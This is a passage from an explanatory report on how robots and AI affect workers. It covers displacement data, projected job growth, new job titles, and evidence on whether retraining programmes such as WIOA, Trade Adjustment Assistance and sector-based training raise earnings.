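Even in Germany, a net effect of zero doesn't mean that no workers lost out. A welder replaced by a robot and the person who took a new job at a nearby clinic may be different people, just as the operators and the typists mostly were.

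### Robots and the people who work beside them

Acemoglu and colleagues studied individual workers using Dutch data for 2009 to 2020. They compared people whose tasks a robot could do, such as routine blue-collar workers, with people in the same industries whose tasks it could not, and found that the two groups had opposite outcomes at firms that adopted robots. These firms had about 15 percent more output and 4 percent more employees than similar firms that did not adopt robots, while the share of their income that went to workers fell by about 5 percentage points.

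| Change in hourly wages after a firm adopts robots | Workers whose tasks robots can do | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing workers across firms | −5.4% | +3.4% |
| Following the same workers over time | −1% | +1.5% |

The estimates in the bottom row are much smaller because firms that adopt robots employed people with higher earning potential even before adopting them, particularly in jobs that robots don't affect. Comparing these firms with others counts part of that earlier difference as an effect of the robots. Following the same person over time removes the difference, so the bottom row is the better guide.

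A 1 percent wage cut is modest, but workers whose tasks robots could do were also less likely to stay employed and worked fewer hours. When competing firms adopted robots, these workers were worse off even if their own employer had not, while the other group's wages rose. This is direct evidence for Restrepo's point about growing firms and their rivals.

The study identifies robots through import records and counts a firm as an adopter once it has imported more than about €2,500 worth. A firm that bought its robot from a Dutch dealer would therefore count as a non-adopter, which probably makes the measured effects somewhat too small. The sample covers industry and transport but not shops, so the results are a better guide to warehouses and ports than to checkouts.

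### Moving to another occupation

Available estimates suggest that workers recover only a little of a wage loss by changing occupation. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that workers in occupations hurt by automation recover about 20 percent of their wage loss by moving to better ones. On average, someone whose pay would have fallen by $5,000 a year would get back $1,000. This average comes from a model, and some workers gain much more while many gain nothing.

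Displaced workers have difficulty changing jobs partly because automation tends to affect similar occupations at the same time. The study estimates that this clustering reduces mobility by about 35 percent compared with a calculation that ignores it. For example, a toll collector used to handling money and dealing with customers might look for work as a cashier, the nearest job, but that occupation is also declining. A cashier who tries warehouse work will find that hand packing is shrinking as well.

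### Displaced American workers in January 2026

The broadest American evidence comes from the government's survey of displaced workers, which it runs every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025. Of those who had held their jobs for at least three years, 66.1 percent were working again in January 2026, 18.3 percent were looking for work, and 15.7 percent had left the labour force.

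| Age in January 2026 | Share working again |
|---|---|
| 25 to 54 | 72.9% |
| 55 to 64 | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% |

Re-employment varied far more by age than by occupation. Of people displaced from sales and office jobs, which include cashiers, 69.2 percent were working again, compared with 65.3 percent of those from production, transport and material-moving jobs, which include drivers and packers. The gap is within the survey's margin of error. However, 22 percent of people displaced from transport and material-moving jobs had left the labour force, up from the previous survey.

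Many of those who found work took a pay cut. Among people who lost a full-time job and were back in full-time work, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. About 1.6 million people had moved from one full-time job to another, so roughly 800,000 matched or beat their old pay, or about one in four of the 3.3 million long-serving workers who were displaced. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because this figure leaves out people whose old job was part-time.

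About 45 percent had received written notice that their job would end, and they were no more likely to be working again than those who had not. In contrast, most of the Massachusetts toll collectors, who had long notice, avoided unemployment. Two things could explain the difference. People who retire or change jobs before the old one ends may never describe themselves as displaced, and a few weeks' notice gives workers little time to arrange anything.

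The survey can't show how much of this displacement automation caused. In the latest results, 44.4 percent of long-serving displaced workers said their position or shift had been abolished, 32.6 percent said their workplace had closed or moved, and 22.9 percent said there was too little work. Automation could have caused any of the three. For example, a cashier whose shop closed because its customers had switched to a more automated online retailer would be counted under closures, and might not know that automation played a part.

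The survey also has no comparison group like the one in the Dutch study. It records what displaced workers earn now and what they earned before, but not what they would be earning if they had kept their jobs. Someone who earns the same in 2026 as in 2023 has missed three years of raises, but the survey still counts them among those earning as much as before.

The survey leaves out the people most affected by attrition and avoided hiring, such as the school-leaver whom a utility never hired as a meter reader. It also leaves out most taxi and ride-hailing drivers, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) defines displaced workers as wage and salary workers.

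## New jobs: where they arise and who gets them

When employers automate, some new jobs involve building, installing and repairing the machines, and others involve supervising them and dealing with the cases they can't handle. The rest are in sectors such as health care, where hiring has little to do with the machines. In the US, care is by far the largest source of new jobs, but its most common new job pays only slightly more than supermarket cashier work.

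### How many jobs each source adds

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the US will have 5.9 million more jobs in 2035 than in 2025, a rise of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade. Growth is slowing partly because the population is ageing, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country*. The bureau assumes full employment when it projects the total, so its breakdown by occupation and industry is more useful.

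Industrial machinery mechanics repair equipment such as conveyor belts and robotic arms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations* projects that their number will rise from 446,900 to 526,600, a gain of 79,700 jobs or 17.8 percent. Automation is the main reason. Automated conveyors have belts, motors and rollers that need regular care, according to the bureau's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*.

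The energy industry is also adding jobs, but from a small base. Utilities have the fastest projected growth of any major sector, yet this amounts to only 58,800 jobs, nearly all in electric power. The bureau attributes the growth to rising demand for electricity, including from AI data centres. Solar panel installers and wind turbine technicians are among the five fastest-growing occupations, but together they are projected to add fewer than 15,000 jobs, 3,500 of them for wind technicians.

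Jobs supervising machines are hard to count because most of them have no occupational category of their own. The bureau counts self-checkout attendants as cashiers. Clerks who check photographs of unreadable number plates probably count as billing clerks or customer service representatives. Waymo's remote assistants number only a few hundred, and about half of them work abroad.

Much of the exception handling is therefore done by shrinking occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other major group, and cites automation, including AI, as a likely cause. Customer service representatives account for 141,800 of those losses.

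The bureau's forecast for customer service representatives looks optimistic. Its employer survey counted 130,180 fewer of them in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. That is nearly as many as the bureau expects the occupation to lose over the next ten years. If the decline continued at 4.8 percent a year, the occupation would lose about a million jobs by 2035. The decline may slow, but the bureau made a similar assumption about a steady decline in meter readers in 2007, and it was wrong.

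Private health care and social assistance will add 2.2 million jobs, or 37 percent of the total. Home health and personal care aides, who help old and disabled people with daily life, account for 847,300 of these, more than the projected loss in office support. The bureau attributes the growth in care to an ageing population and more chronic disease, so most of these jobs would appear even without automation, though displaced workers can move into them.

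| Occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 | Median pay in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | −200,600 | $32,880 |
| General office clerks | −156,200 | $45,010 |
| Customer service representatives | −141,800 | $44,770 |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | −62,800 | $45,260 |
| Home health and personal care aides | +847,300 | $35,800 |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | +79,700 | $64,520 |
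| Solar panel installers | +11,300 | $53,140 |
| Wind turbine technicians | +3,500 | $64,120 |

Cashiers, shipping clerks and hand packers together lose about 291,000 jobs in these projections. Machinery mechanics, solar installers and wind technicians gain about 94,500, or roughly one for every three lost. That ratio overstates the number of jobs created by machines in shops and warehouses, because half of all machinery mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights work in manufacturing.

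### How the census identifies new job titles

Projections cover occupations that already exist, so they don't show whether technology leads to new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) investigated this by going through the reference books that census staff use to classify jobs.

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. A coder looks up each description in the Census Alphabetical Index, a list of about 30,000 job titles, and assigns it to one of several hundred official occupations. If coders keep finding descriptions that fit no title, they report them to managers, who add a new title if the job is distinct and common enough. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in 1900 and as aeroplane inventor in 1910, but "Airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950.

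Autor and colleagues compared successive editions up to 2018 to find the titles that were new in each. They used software to match similar titles and then checked the results by hand to avoid counting a new name for an old job. "Software applications developer" didn't count, for example, because "software developer" was already listed.

Some of the new titles describe work with machines, such as controller of remotely piloted vehicles (1980), wind turbine technician (2010) and cybersecurity analyst (2018). Others reflect changes in taste or income. Tattooers entered the index in 1950, conference planners in 1990 and sommeliers in 2010.

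By this method, about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that were not in the index in 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

### What the 60 percent does not prove

The figure is an estimate, because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method assumes that 5 percent of its workers hold new ones. That would be too high if new titles had fewer workers on average than old ones.

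Later research by the same team suggests that this often happens. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used confidential census records in which people describe their own jobs. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970, whereas the earlier method gives about a third. If the earlier method overstated the 60 percent figure by the same proportion, the true share would be about a third. The error is probably smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, which have had longer to attract workers, so the true share is likely between a third and 60 percent.

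A new job title doesn't necessarily mean a new kind of work. A solar electrician is an electrician who specialises in solar panels, and sommeliers worked in restaurants long before 2010, but there were too few of them to get their own title. The index also keeps most titles that have fallen out of use, so researchers can't use it to compare new work with work that has disappeared.

The estimate also does not show who got the new jobs. It would be the same whether they went to displaced clerks or to workers two generations later.

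### Which inventions lead to new work

Autor and colleagues also tested whether automation itself produces new job titles. They compared the text of American patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with each occupation's tasks, as listed in a federal dictionary of occupations, and with its job titles, which describe what it produces. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks, and as augmentation if it resembled the titles. Augmentation means an invention that makes the workers' output better or more varied.

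Researchers' software matched a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine to mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails to beauty workers, an occupation that gained the title "fingernail technician" in 2000.

Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles and more jobs, while automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. This difference is more convincing because the two kinds of patent tend to affect the same occupations. To check that the patents caused the changes, Autor and colleagues looked only at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held.

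On this evidence, self-checkout kiosks are unlikely to produce new kinds of cashier. But the test compares each occupation with the patents that affect it, so it doesn't rule out new work for others, such as the technicians who repair the kiosks.

The 2024 paper also found that the harm from automation patents has grown since 1980, while the benefit from augmentation patents has not. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too crude to settle the point.

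Customer demand, as well as technology, affects where new job titles appear. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the creation of new titles in the occupations it hit, while changes in the population's age mix sped it up in others. Those demographic changes help explain why low-paid personal services gained so many new titles with little new technology.

### From offices and factories to professions and personal care

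Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing jobs, so people without a degree could often find it in factories and offices at middling pay. After 1980, far less new work appeared in clerical, production, construction and transport jobs. New professional jobs fully offset this decline for graduates. People without a college education mostly got new jobs in low-paid personal and health services, with a small increase in new professional jobs.

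The 2026 figures, which come from individual workers, show the same shift. In 1950 more than four in ten people in new work were in production or clerical jobs. In 2011–2023 more than four in ten were professionals or managers. The new service jobs open to people without a degree also tend to be less specialised than the production and clerical jobs of the earlier period, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*

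When dial exchanges replaced switchboards, some young women became typists and secretaries, but that office work has since become scarce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* now lists typists first, with employment projected to fall from 40,400 to 26,500 by 2035, and telephone operators second, with only 3,500 left. The closest fast-growing equivalent for young people without a degree is care work, which pays about $13,500 a year less than typing.

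### Who holds new work, and what it pays

Younger and more educated people are more likely to hold new job titles, even compared with others in the same occupation, industry and county. Autor and colleagues found that people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold one than high school graduates, against an average of 18.3 percent. Workers under 30 were the most likely to hold one and those aged 55 to 64 the least. City residents were more likely to hold one than rural residents of the same county, as were white workers compared with others.

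People in new work earn about 17 percent more on average, mostly because new job titles are concentrated in better-paid occupations. When Autor and colleagues compared similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap was about 1.8 percent. A displaced worker's pay therefore depends much more on the choice of occupation than on whether the job title is new.

The gap is larger for recent titles and for those linked to a technology, such as database administrator. The table shows the gap in log points, which are close to percentages for gaps of this size.

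| When the title entered the index | All new work | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | About 0 | −1.3 |

Autor and colleagues think the extra pay in recent job titles rewards scarce skills and fades as more people learn them. They consider it less likely that these titles are for kinds of work that will always pay better, because the pay gap is smaller for older titles both in technology and outside it. A worker who trains for a new speciality may therefore find that the extra pay has shrunk by mid-career.

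People who have worked in new kinds of jobs are more likely than others to do so again. In census records linked for the same individuals, 19 percent of those who held a new job title in 1940 also held one in 1950, compared with 7.2 percent of everyone else. They also earned slightly more in 1950, even after accounting for their 1940 occupation and pay and for whether they were in new work in 1950. Experience may have given them useful skills, or employers may have picked more capable people, and the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

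### New work from wartime factories

During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in places that previously had none. Autor and colleagues compared counties that got a new government-financed plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that got none. They left out neighbouring counties and the major manufacturing centres, so most of the remaining counties were not urban.

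In 1940, before the plants were built, the counties that later got them and the counties that didn't had the same share of workers in new job titles. By 1950, the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the gap was about twice as large within manufacturing. Nearly all of the extra new work was linked to technology.

Local people got much of the new work. Workers who already lived in those counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in new work by 1950 than comparable workers elsewhere. This is good evidence that large public investment can bring skilled new work to places outside the big cities and to people who don't move.

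The effect was small, though, since 0.35 percentage points is 70 jobs in a county with 20,000 workers. The plants contributed more through ordinary employment, which also grew faster in those counties. The government was buying the factories' output in wartime, so a subsidised battery plant or wind farm today might not have the same effect.

### Can displaced workers reach the growing jobs?

In terms of pay, care work is a reasonable replacement for the lowest-paid jobs that machines have taken over, but a poor one for the rest. A cashier who becomes a home care aide would gain about $2,900 a year at median pay. Office clerks, customer service representatives and shipping clerks who made the same move would each lose about a fifth of their pay. A utility meter reader, who earns about $63,000 for full-time work, would lose more than two-fifths.

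Median pay in machinery repair is 43 percent higher than a shipping clerk's and nearly double a cashier's. Workers usually need a high school diploma and more than a year of on-the-job training. The lowest-paid tenth of mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights earned less than $44,430 in 2024, so a beginner might start at roughly a shipping clerk's pay. Overtime is common, and some mechanics also work nights or weekends.

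The main obstacle to moving into repair work is the small number of openings. In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 54,200 openings a year across the three repair occupations, mostly to replace people who leave. About 541,000 people leave cashier jobs each year. Even if former cashiers filled every repair opening, nine in ten of those leaving would have to find something else. Many of them are students or others who never planned to stay, but packers and clerks would compete for the same openings.

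Growth is also faster in jobs that require more education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Typical Entry-Level Education* gives these figures for 2024–34:

| Usual requirement for entry | Projected growth |
|---|---|
| No formal credential | 1.6% |
| High school diploma | 1.7% |
| Vocational award short of a degree | 5.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 5.6% |
| Master's degree | 10.2% |

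Jobs that require a high school diploma or less make up 59 percent of the total, but by these figures they account for only about 1.7 million of the 5.2 million jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the economy to add over ten years. Home care aides account for 739,800 of those 1.7 million, according to the bureau's *Most New Jobs by Typical Entry-Level Education*. That leaves fewer than a million other new jobs for workers without further education, although employers will also need to replace workers who leave existing jobs.

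Electricians are the best-paid large group among those jobs, with 77,400 new positions and median pay of $62,350. Light truck drivers have 78,900 new positions and median pay of $44,140, but developers of driverless vans are trying to automate part of that job.

Older workers have a harder time moving into the technical jobs. A shipping clerk who trains as a mechanic at 58 might have seven years to earn the higher pay, compared with nearly forty for one who trains at 28. Employers who pay for the training have the same reason to prefer younger applicants. This fits the survey of displaced workers, in which people aged 55 to 64 were much less likely than younger ones to be working again.

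Shops are everywhere, and many of the remaining meter readers work for local governments, but new work is concentrated in cities. A displaced worker in a small town may have to move to become a robot or wind turbine technician. Care work is usually the easiest growing job to find without moving, because old people need help at home in every town.

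## What retraining programmes have achieved

A shipping clerk who wants to become a machinery mechanic usually needs training, and governments have paid for such training for decades. The main American law behind it today is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that about 70 percent of recent WIOA participants had a job within a year of leaving the programme. Some of them would have found jobs anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many.

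### Why before-and-after figures mislead

People who enrol in training differ from people who don't. They may be more determined, have someone to look after their children, or live near a good college. If they later earn more than others, part of the gap comes from those advantages rather than the course.

Earnings also tend to fall shortly before people enrol, because losing a job or some shifts often prompts them to seek help. Economists call this the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who wrote about it in 1978. Suppose a packer normally earns $8,000 a quarter, drops to $5,000 when the warehouse cuts shifts, takes a course and then earns $8,200. Comparing earnings just before and after the course gives a gain of $3,200, but if the packer's earnings would have returned to $8,000 anyway, the course added only $200.

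Jacobs and Canedy compiled records of 23 million completed periods in WIOA programmes, which probably have the same problem. Among people who received training and had complete records, about 76 percent earned more afterwards than before, after adjusting for inflation. But trainees had earned only about half as much as other participants before enrolling, so they had more room to recover. The calculation also leaves out people who found no work afterwards, which makes the result look better.

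A randomised trial avoids both problems by using a lottery to decide who is offered training. On average, people who are offered it and people who are not are then equally determined and have had the same recent dip in earnings, so any later gap between the two groups comes from the offer.

When training places aren't assigned by lottery, researchers can pair each trainee with a similar person who didn't train. Matching removes the differences that appear in the records, such as age, schooling and past occupation, but not hidden ones such as determination. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde showed that studies without random assignment had failed to reproduce the results of an experiment, and economists have argued since about how far better methods solve the problem. Researchers can also compare similar people who got or missed training because of an accident in how a programme worked.

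### Trainees from occupations exposed to AI

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses matching and records of 1.9 million periods of publicly funded training from 2012 to 2024 to study whether training helps people from occupations whose tasks AI could do. It identifies these occupations with a score for how suitable each occupation's tasks are for machine learning. Cashiers score high and hand packers score low.

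The researchers compared each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help from the public employment service. The two had to have left in the same year and come from the same broad occupation group, with similar exposure to AI. Among those who met these conditions, the researchers chose the person closest to the trainee in age, sex, race, education, benefits and location.

A caseworker has to approve each person for training. Hyman and colleagues argue that this adds an element of chance to who gets trained, though a caseworker might also pick the people most likely to succeed. Earnings records ease that concern, because trainees and their matches earned within about $100 a quarter of each other before the trainees enrolled, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings.

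The version of the paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in August 2025 gives these average gains over the three quarters after training, in 2010 dollars:

| Trainees | Gain per quarter over matched job seekers |
|---|---|
| Came from more AI-exposed occupations | $1,466 |
| Came from less AI-exposed occupations | $1,945 |
| Trained for more AI-exposed occupations | $1,039 |
| Trained for less AI-exposed occupations | $2,272 |

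Earnings rose by about 14 percent for trainees from exposed occupations, a quarter less in dollars than for trainees from other occupations. The new occupation mattered more than the old one, since people who trained for exposed work gained less than half as much as those who trained for other work.

In the August version of the paper, which covered 1.6 million training periods up to 2023, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains in every group came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. In the current version, they find that people from less exposed occupations gained a lot throughout the period. The gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024.

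The researchers have also changed their explanation for the rise. In August they emphasised the tight job market, in which employers might be more willing to take a chance on someone with a certificate. They now attribute the rise mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to an increase in courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. Both explanations suggest that workers gain more by leaving exposed work than by specialising further in it. The size of the gain is less certain because the estimate has changed with each revision.

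The estimates also use far fewer training periods than the headline number. Local offices don't have to report occupations, and only 22 percent of training records included them at every stage. After other exclusions, the August estimates used 108,215 training periods. People whose occupations were missing looked similar to the rest in most respects, so the missing data probably matter less than the short follow-up.

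Three quarters is too short a time to tell whether training pays for itself. Trainees from exposed occupations spent almost two quarters longer in the programme than the workers they were matched with. Someone who could otherwise have worked at the old wage of about $10,900 a quarter would give up roughly $21,000. Earning that back would take three and a half years at a gain of $1,466 a quarter, or less than two years at $3,000. People with no job available give up much less.

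### Trade Adjustment Assistance and the luck of the investigator

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) followed workers for much longer and relied on chance variation instead of matching. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which closed to new applicants in July 2022, paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers, their union or their employer filed a petition, and a Labor Department investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused the layoffs.

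Supervisors assigned petitions mainly by which investigator had time, and partly by who knew the industry. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Two groups of workers laid off from the same industry could therefore get different answers depending on who handled their petition.

Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of their other cases that they approved. He compared petitions from the same industry and controlled for the investigators' experience in each industry. A petition that went to an investigator 10 percentage points more lenient was about 6 points more likely to succeed. Hyman used these differences in leniency, along with Census Bureau records, to estimate how approval affected the earnings of about 300,000 displaced workers.

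Workers whose petitions were approved gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions failed. About two-thirds of the gain came from being employed more of the time and the rest from higher pay. The yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

Training length may explain why the gains faded. The gains lasted in states where participants typically trained for longer and faded in the others. Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date. States with longer training could differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

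The programme's training cost about $10,000 a year per participant for two years, and participants received about $15,000 a year in extended benefits while they studied. Hyman estimates a return to society of between 0 and 9 percent a year, depending on how much the taxes that pay for the programme harm the economy. Workers earned a much higher return on their own share of the cost.

The $50,000 estimate is an average over everyone whose petition succeeded, including people who never used the benefits. An earlier evaluation estimated that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers used them. If all the gain went to those workers, they would each have earned, on average, $110,000 to $200,000 more over ten years. That is a large gain for people who had earned about $27,000 a year, so either a larger share of these workers used the benefits or the $50,000 estimate is too high.

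### A lottery at 28 local job centre networks

The US government tested its general training programmes with a lottery just before WIOA replaced the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA). The research company Mathematica ran the trial and reported it in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). The trial covered the two programmes that serve low-income adults and dislocated workers (people who have been laid off).

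Mathematica picked 30 local areas at random, and 28 took part, including two replacements. More than 34,000 job seekers joined between November 2011 and April 2013, and a lottery assigned each of them to one of three groups. The first could use all services, including training, the second could use everything except training, and the third could use only the basic services open to anyone, such as job listings. These restrictions lasted 15 months. Veterans and Trade Adjustment Assistance participants were not part of the trial.

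The middle tier of help, such as one-to-one sessions with a counsellor, raised earnings. The U.S. Department of Labor calls the evidence on training inconclusive, though it suggests no positive effect in the 30 months after people joined.

The result was inconclusive because the groups didn't differ much in how many people trained. Job seekers could pay for a course in other ways, such as with a federal Pell Grant, and many of those who could get public money for training didn't use it. If 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other trained, and training raised earnings by $1,000 a quarter, the group averages would differ by only $100, which is easy to miss among people whose earnings vary by thousands. The trial therefore tested the offer of public money for training more than training itself.

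Thirty months is also short when many people spend part of that time studying. The TAA workers in Hyman's study were behind for about two years before they moved ahead. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) examines laid-off workers who enrolled in further education, including a group who received WIA training, more than half of whom had worked in manufacturing. The effects for that group may keep growing after the data end.

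### Training for one sector, with its employers

The best results from randomised trials come from sector-based programmes, which prepare low-wage workers for jobs in one industry. They screen applicants, teach the trade and general workplace skills, and help with problems that make people drop out. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised evaluations of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training and stayed higher.

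At those rates, a cashier on the median wage of $32,880 would earn between about $3,900 and $11,200 more a year. The largest raise would bring their pay close to a shipping clerk's, which is a real improvement but not a move into well-paid technical work.

Participants earned more mostly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations, not only because more of them had jobs. Katz and colleagues think certified skills that many employers recognise played a large part. Companies tend not to teach these skills because a competitor can hire the worker afterwards. The programmes also gave people access to well-paid industries where employers didn't usually consider them.

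WorkAdvance, one of the programmes in the review, ran at four sites. Its designers thought staff could give useful guidance only if they knew a sector's employers well (Hendra, Schaberg and colleagues, 2016, *Two-Year Impacts of a Sectorial Training Program for Low-Income Individuals*).

### Why the results differ

| Study | Programme | Comparison | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyman and colleagues | WIOA and WIA training | Matched job seekers | About $3,000 a quarter for people from AI-exposed occupations in 2022–2024 |
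| Hyman | TAA | Lenient and strict investigators | About $50,000 over ten years, then none |
| Mathematica | WIA training | Lottery | Inconclusive, probably not positive within 30 months |
| Katz and colleagues | Sector-based programmes | Lotteries | 12 to 34 percent |

Retraining seems to work better when employers are involved. Jacobs and Canedy score each WIOA participant on whether pay rose and work became less routine. About 71 percent of apprentices and of people in courses built for a particular employer improved on this measure, compared with 59 percent in ordinary occupational courses. But the average pay gain was smaller for apprentices than for people in ordinary courses, so an apprenticeship looks safer but not more lucrative. Employers also choose their apprentices, which may explain part of the apprentices' success. Only about 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24 involved an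 apprenticeship.

Screening helps explain the gains from sector programmes. Staff first select applicants they judge able to finish, and a lottery then decides which of them get a place. The comparison is therefore fair, but it measures the effect only on people who passed the screening. A programme that took everyone would probably produce smaller gains.

Longer and better-funded training also seems to help. TAA spent around $20,000 on two years of training, while a typical WIOA voucher is worth about $2,500. TAA also paid people an income, but only while they were enrolled, which let them finish their courses. Hyman's evidence suggests that the lasting gains came from the training rather than the income, but many workers could not have afforded to train without that income.

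The evidence conflicts on whether retraining works better in a strong or weak job market. The WIA trial recruited people in the slow recovery after the 2008 recession, and the Labor Department says the findings might have been different in a stronger economy or with more money. Hyman and colleagues' August version found the largest gains when workers were scarce. But a review of more than 200 evaluations by David Card and others found signs that programmes work better when unemployment is high, and the workers in Hyman's TAA study gained almost twice as much in counties with high unemployment.

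These findings may be compatible. In a county with few jobs, laid-off workers who don't retrain do badly, so even a modest course can make a large difference, particularly if it helps them leave. Approved TAA workers in such places were about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 50 points more likely to change industry. Moving helps less in a national slump, when jobs are scarce everywhere.

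The state of the economy also distorts before-and-after figures. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of participants who came out ahead fell from 65 percent in the 2020 programme year to 48 percent in 2023. Over roughly the same years, Hyman and colleagues found that trainees from exposed occupations increased their lead over matched job seekers who had not trained. These findings can both be true if the untrained job seekers fared even worse.

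### The sceptics and the reply

In the Brookings commentary *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, Julian Jacobs (2025) argues against relying on retraining. He cites a randomised trial of an earlier federal programme, from 1987 to 1992, that found no significant improvement in employment or earnings, and the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) trial, which found none from training. A matched comparison found that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) participants were still earning slightly less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs.

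Jacobs also gives reasons to expect weak results from retraining. There may not be enough good jobs to train for. Trainees give up time and wages, which people without savings can't spare, and workers close to retirement may not be interested. Nobody can predict reliably which occupations will be safe, so some people retrain for jobs that machines may also take over. He accepts that the evidence on sector programmes is overwhelmingly positive, but doubts that the results will hold more widely. Such programmes may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

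There are good objections to part of his evidence. The TAA comparison followed people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Those who trained for two or three years were then looking for work in or near the worst recession in decades, and the study ended soon afterwards. Hyman's longer study found a similar loss at first and a gain later. The WIA trial, as its sponsor says, didn't settle whether training works.

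Supporters also argue that the US has mostly tried a limited form of retraining. Only about 5 percent of WIOA participants receive any training, and Jacobs and Canedy themselves say their findings describe WIOA as it operates now, not retraining in general. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), published by the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, draws on TAA to propose faster help, long-term funding, and compensation alongside training. Jacobs and Canedy also cite evidence that TAA's wage insurance, which topped up the pay of people who took a worse-paid job, may have got people back to work sooner and raised their long-run earnings.

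That reply doesn't fully answer the objection about the number of good jobs. If a sector programme places a former cashier in a repair job that another applicant would have got, the trial measures the cashier's gain but not the other person's loss. The loss is smaller where employers can't fill their vacancies, which is another reason for programmes to work closely with employers. A large programme in an industry with few openings would soon displace other applicants.

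### Cashiers, clerks and warehouse workers

Hyman and colleagues' matched sample is the most direct evidence on these workers because it includes thousands of them. The paper gives no separate estimate for cashiers or packers, so the gains below are the August averages for everyone from the more exposed or less exposed half of occupations.

| Occupation before training | Trainees in the sample | Average gain per quarter for the wider group |
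|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 3,851 | $1,466 |
| Cashiers | 1,993 | $1,466 |
| General office clerks | 1,379 | $1,466 |
| Labourers who move freight and stock by hand | 1,923 | $1,945 |
| Forklift and similar operators | 793 | $1,945 |
| Hand packers | 616 | $1,945 |

Warehouse workers count as less exposed because the score measures what machine learning software can do and gives little weight to robots. Their larger gains therefore don't show how safe their old jobs were.

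Few of these workers retrain for better-paid work that uses AI more. Hyman and colleagues call an occupation "AI-retrainable" if its workers, on average, moved into jobs that were both better paid and more exposed to AI, compared with their matches. Between 25 and 40 percent of all occupations qualified, but only 21 to 23 percent of those that started out highly exposed did. Of 23 broad groups, legal occupations ranked first, and office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives and general clerks, ranked second to last.

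Customer service representatives who retrained mostly went into physical jobs such as truck driving and moving goods. Jacobs and Canedy found the same pattern among all WIOA trainees. Customer service representatives and cashiers were the two most common occupations before training, while heavy truck drivers were the most common afterwards at 16 percent, followed by registered nurses at 5 percent. A clerk who becomes a truck driver leaves work that AI software could do for work that Aurora and other companies are trying to automate. Because there are few driverless trucks so far, the new job may still be a good choice for someone of 55, but it is riskier for someone of 25.

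Training raises pay more often than it moves people out of routine work. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, 39 percent of trainees moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29 percent to jobs with less routine manual work. Among people who received only lighter help, about 22 percent made each kind of move. Jacobs and Canedy also cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that roughly 40 percent of WIOA trainees go into low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant.

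In the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, Karen Ni, who wrote the study with Hyman, also warns against reading too much into it and doesn't conclude that everyone should take a course. The trainees had earned about $40,000 a year on average and had lost their jobs for various reasons, not just automation.

Workers in exposed occupations also differ in how well they could cope with job loss. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 356 occupations on characteristics that help workers change jobs. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations rated above the median. But according to Brookings, 6.1 million workers are highly exposed and have little capacity to adapt.

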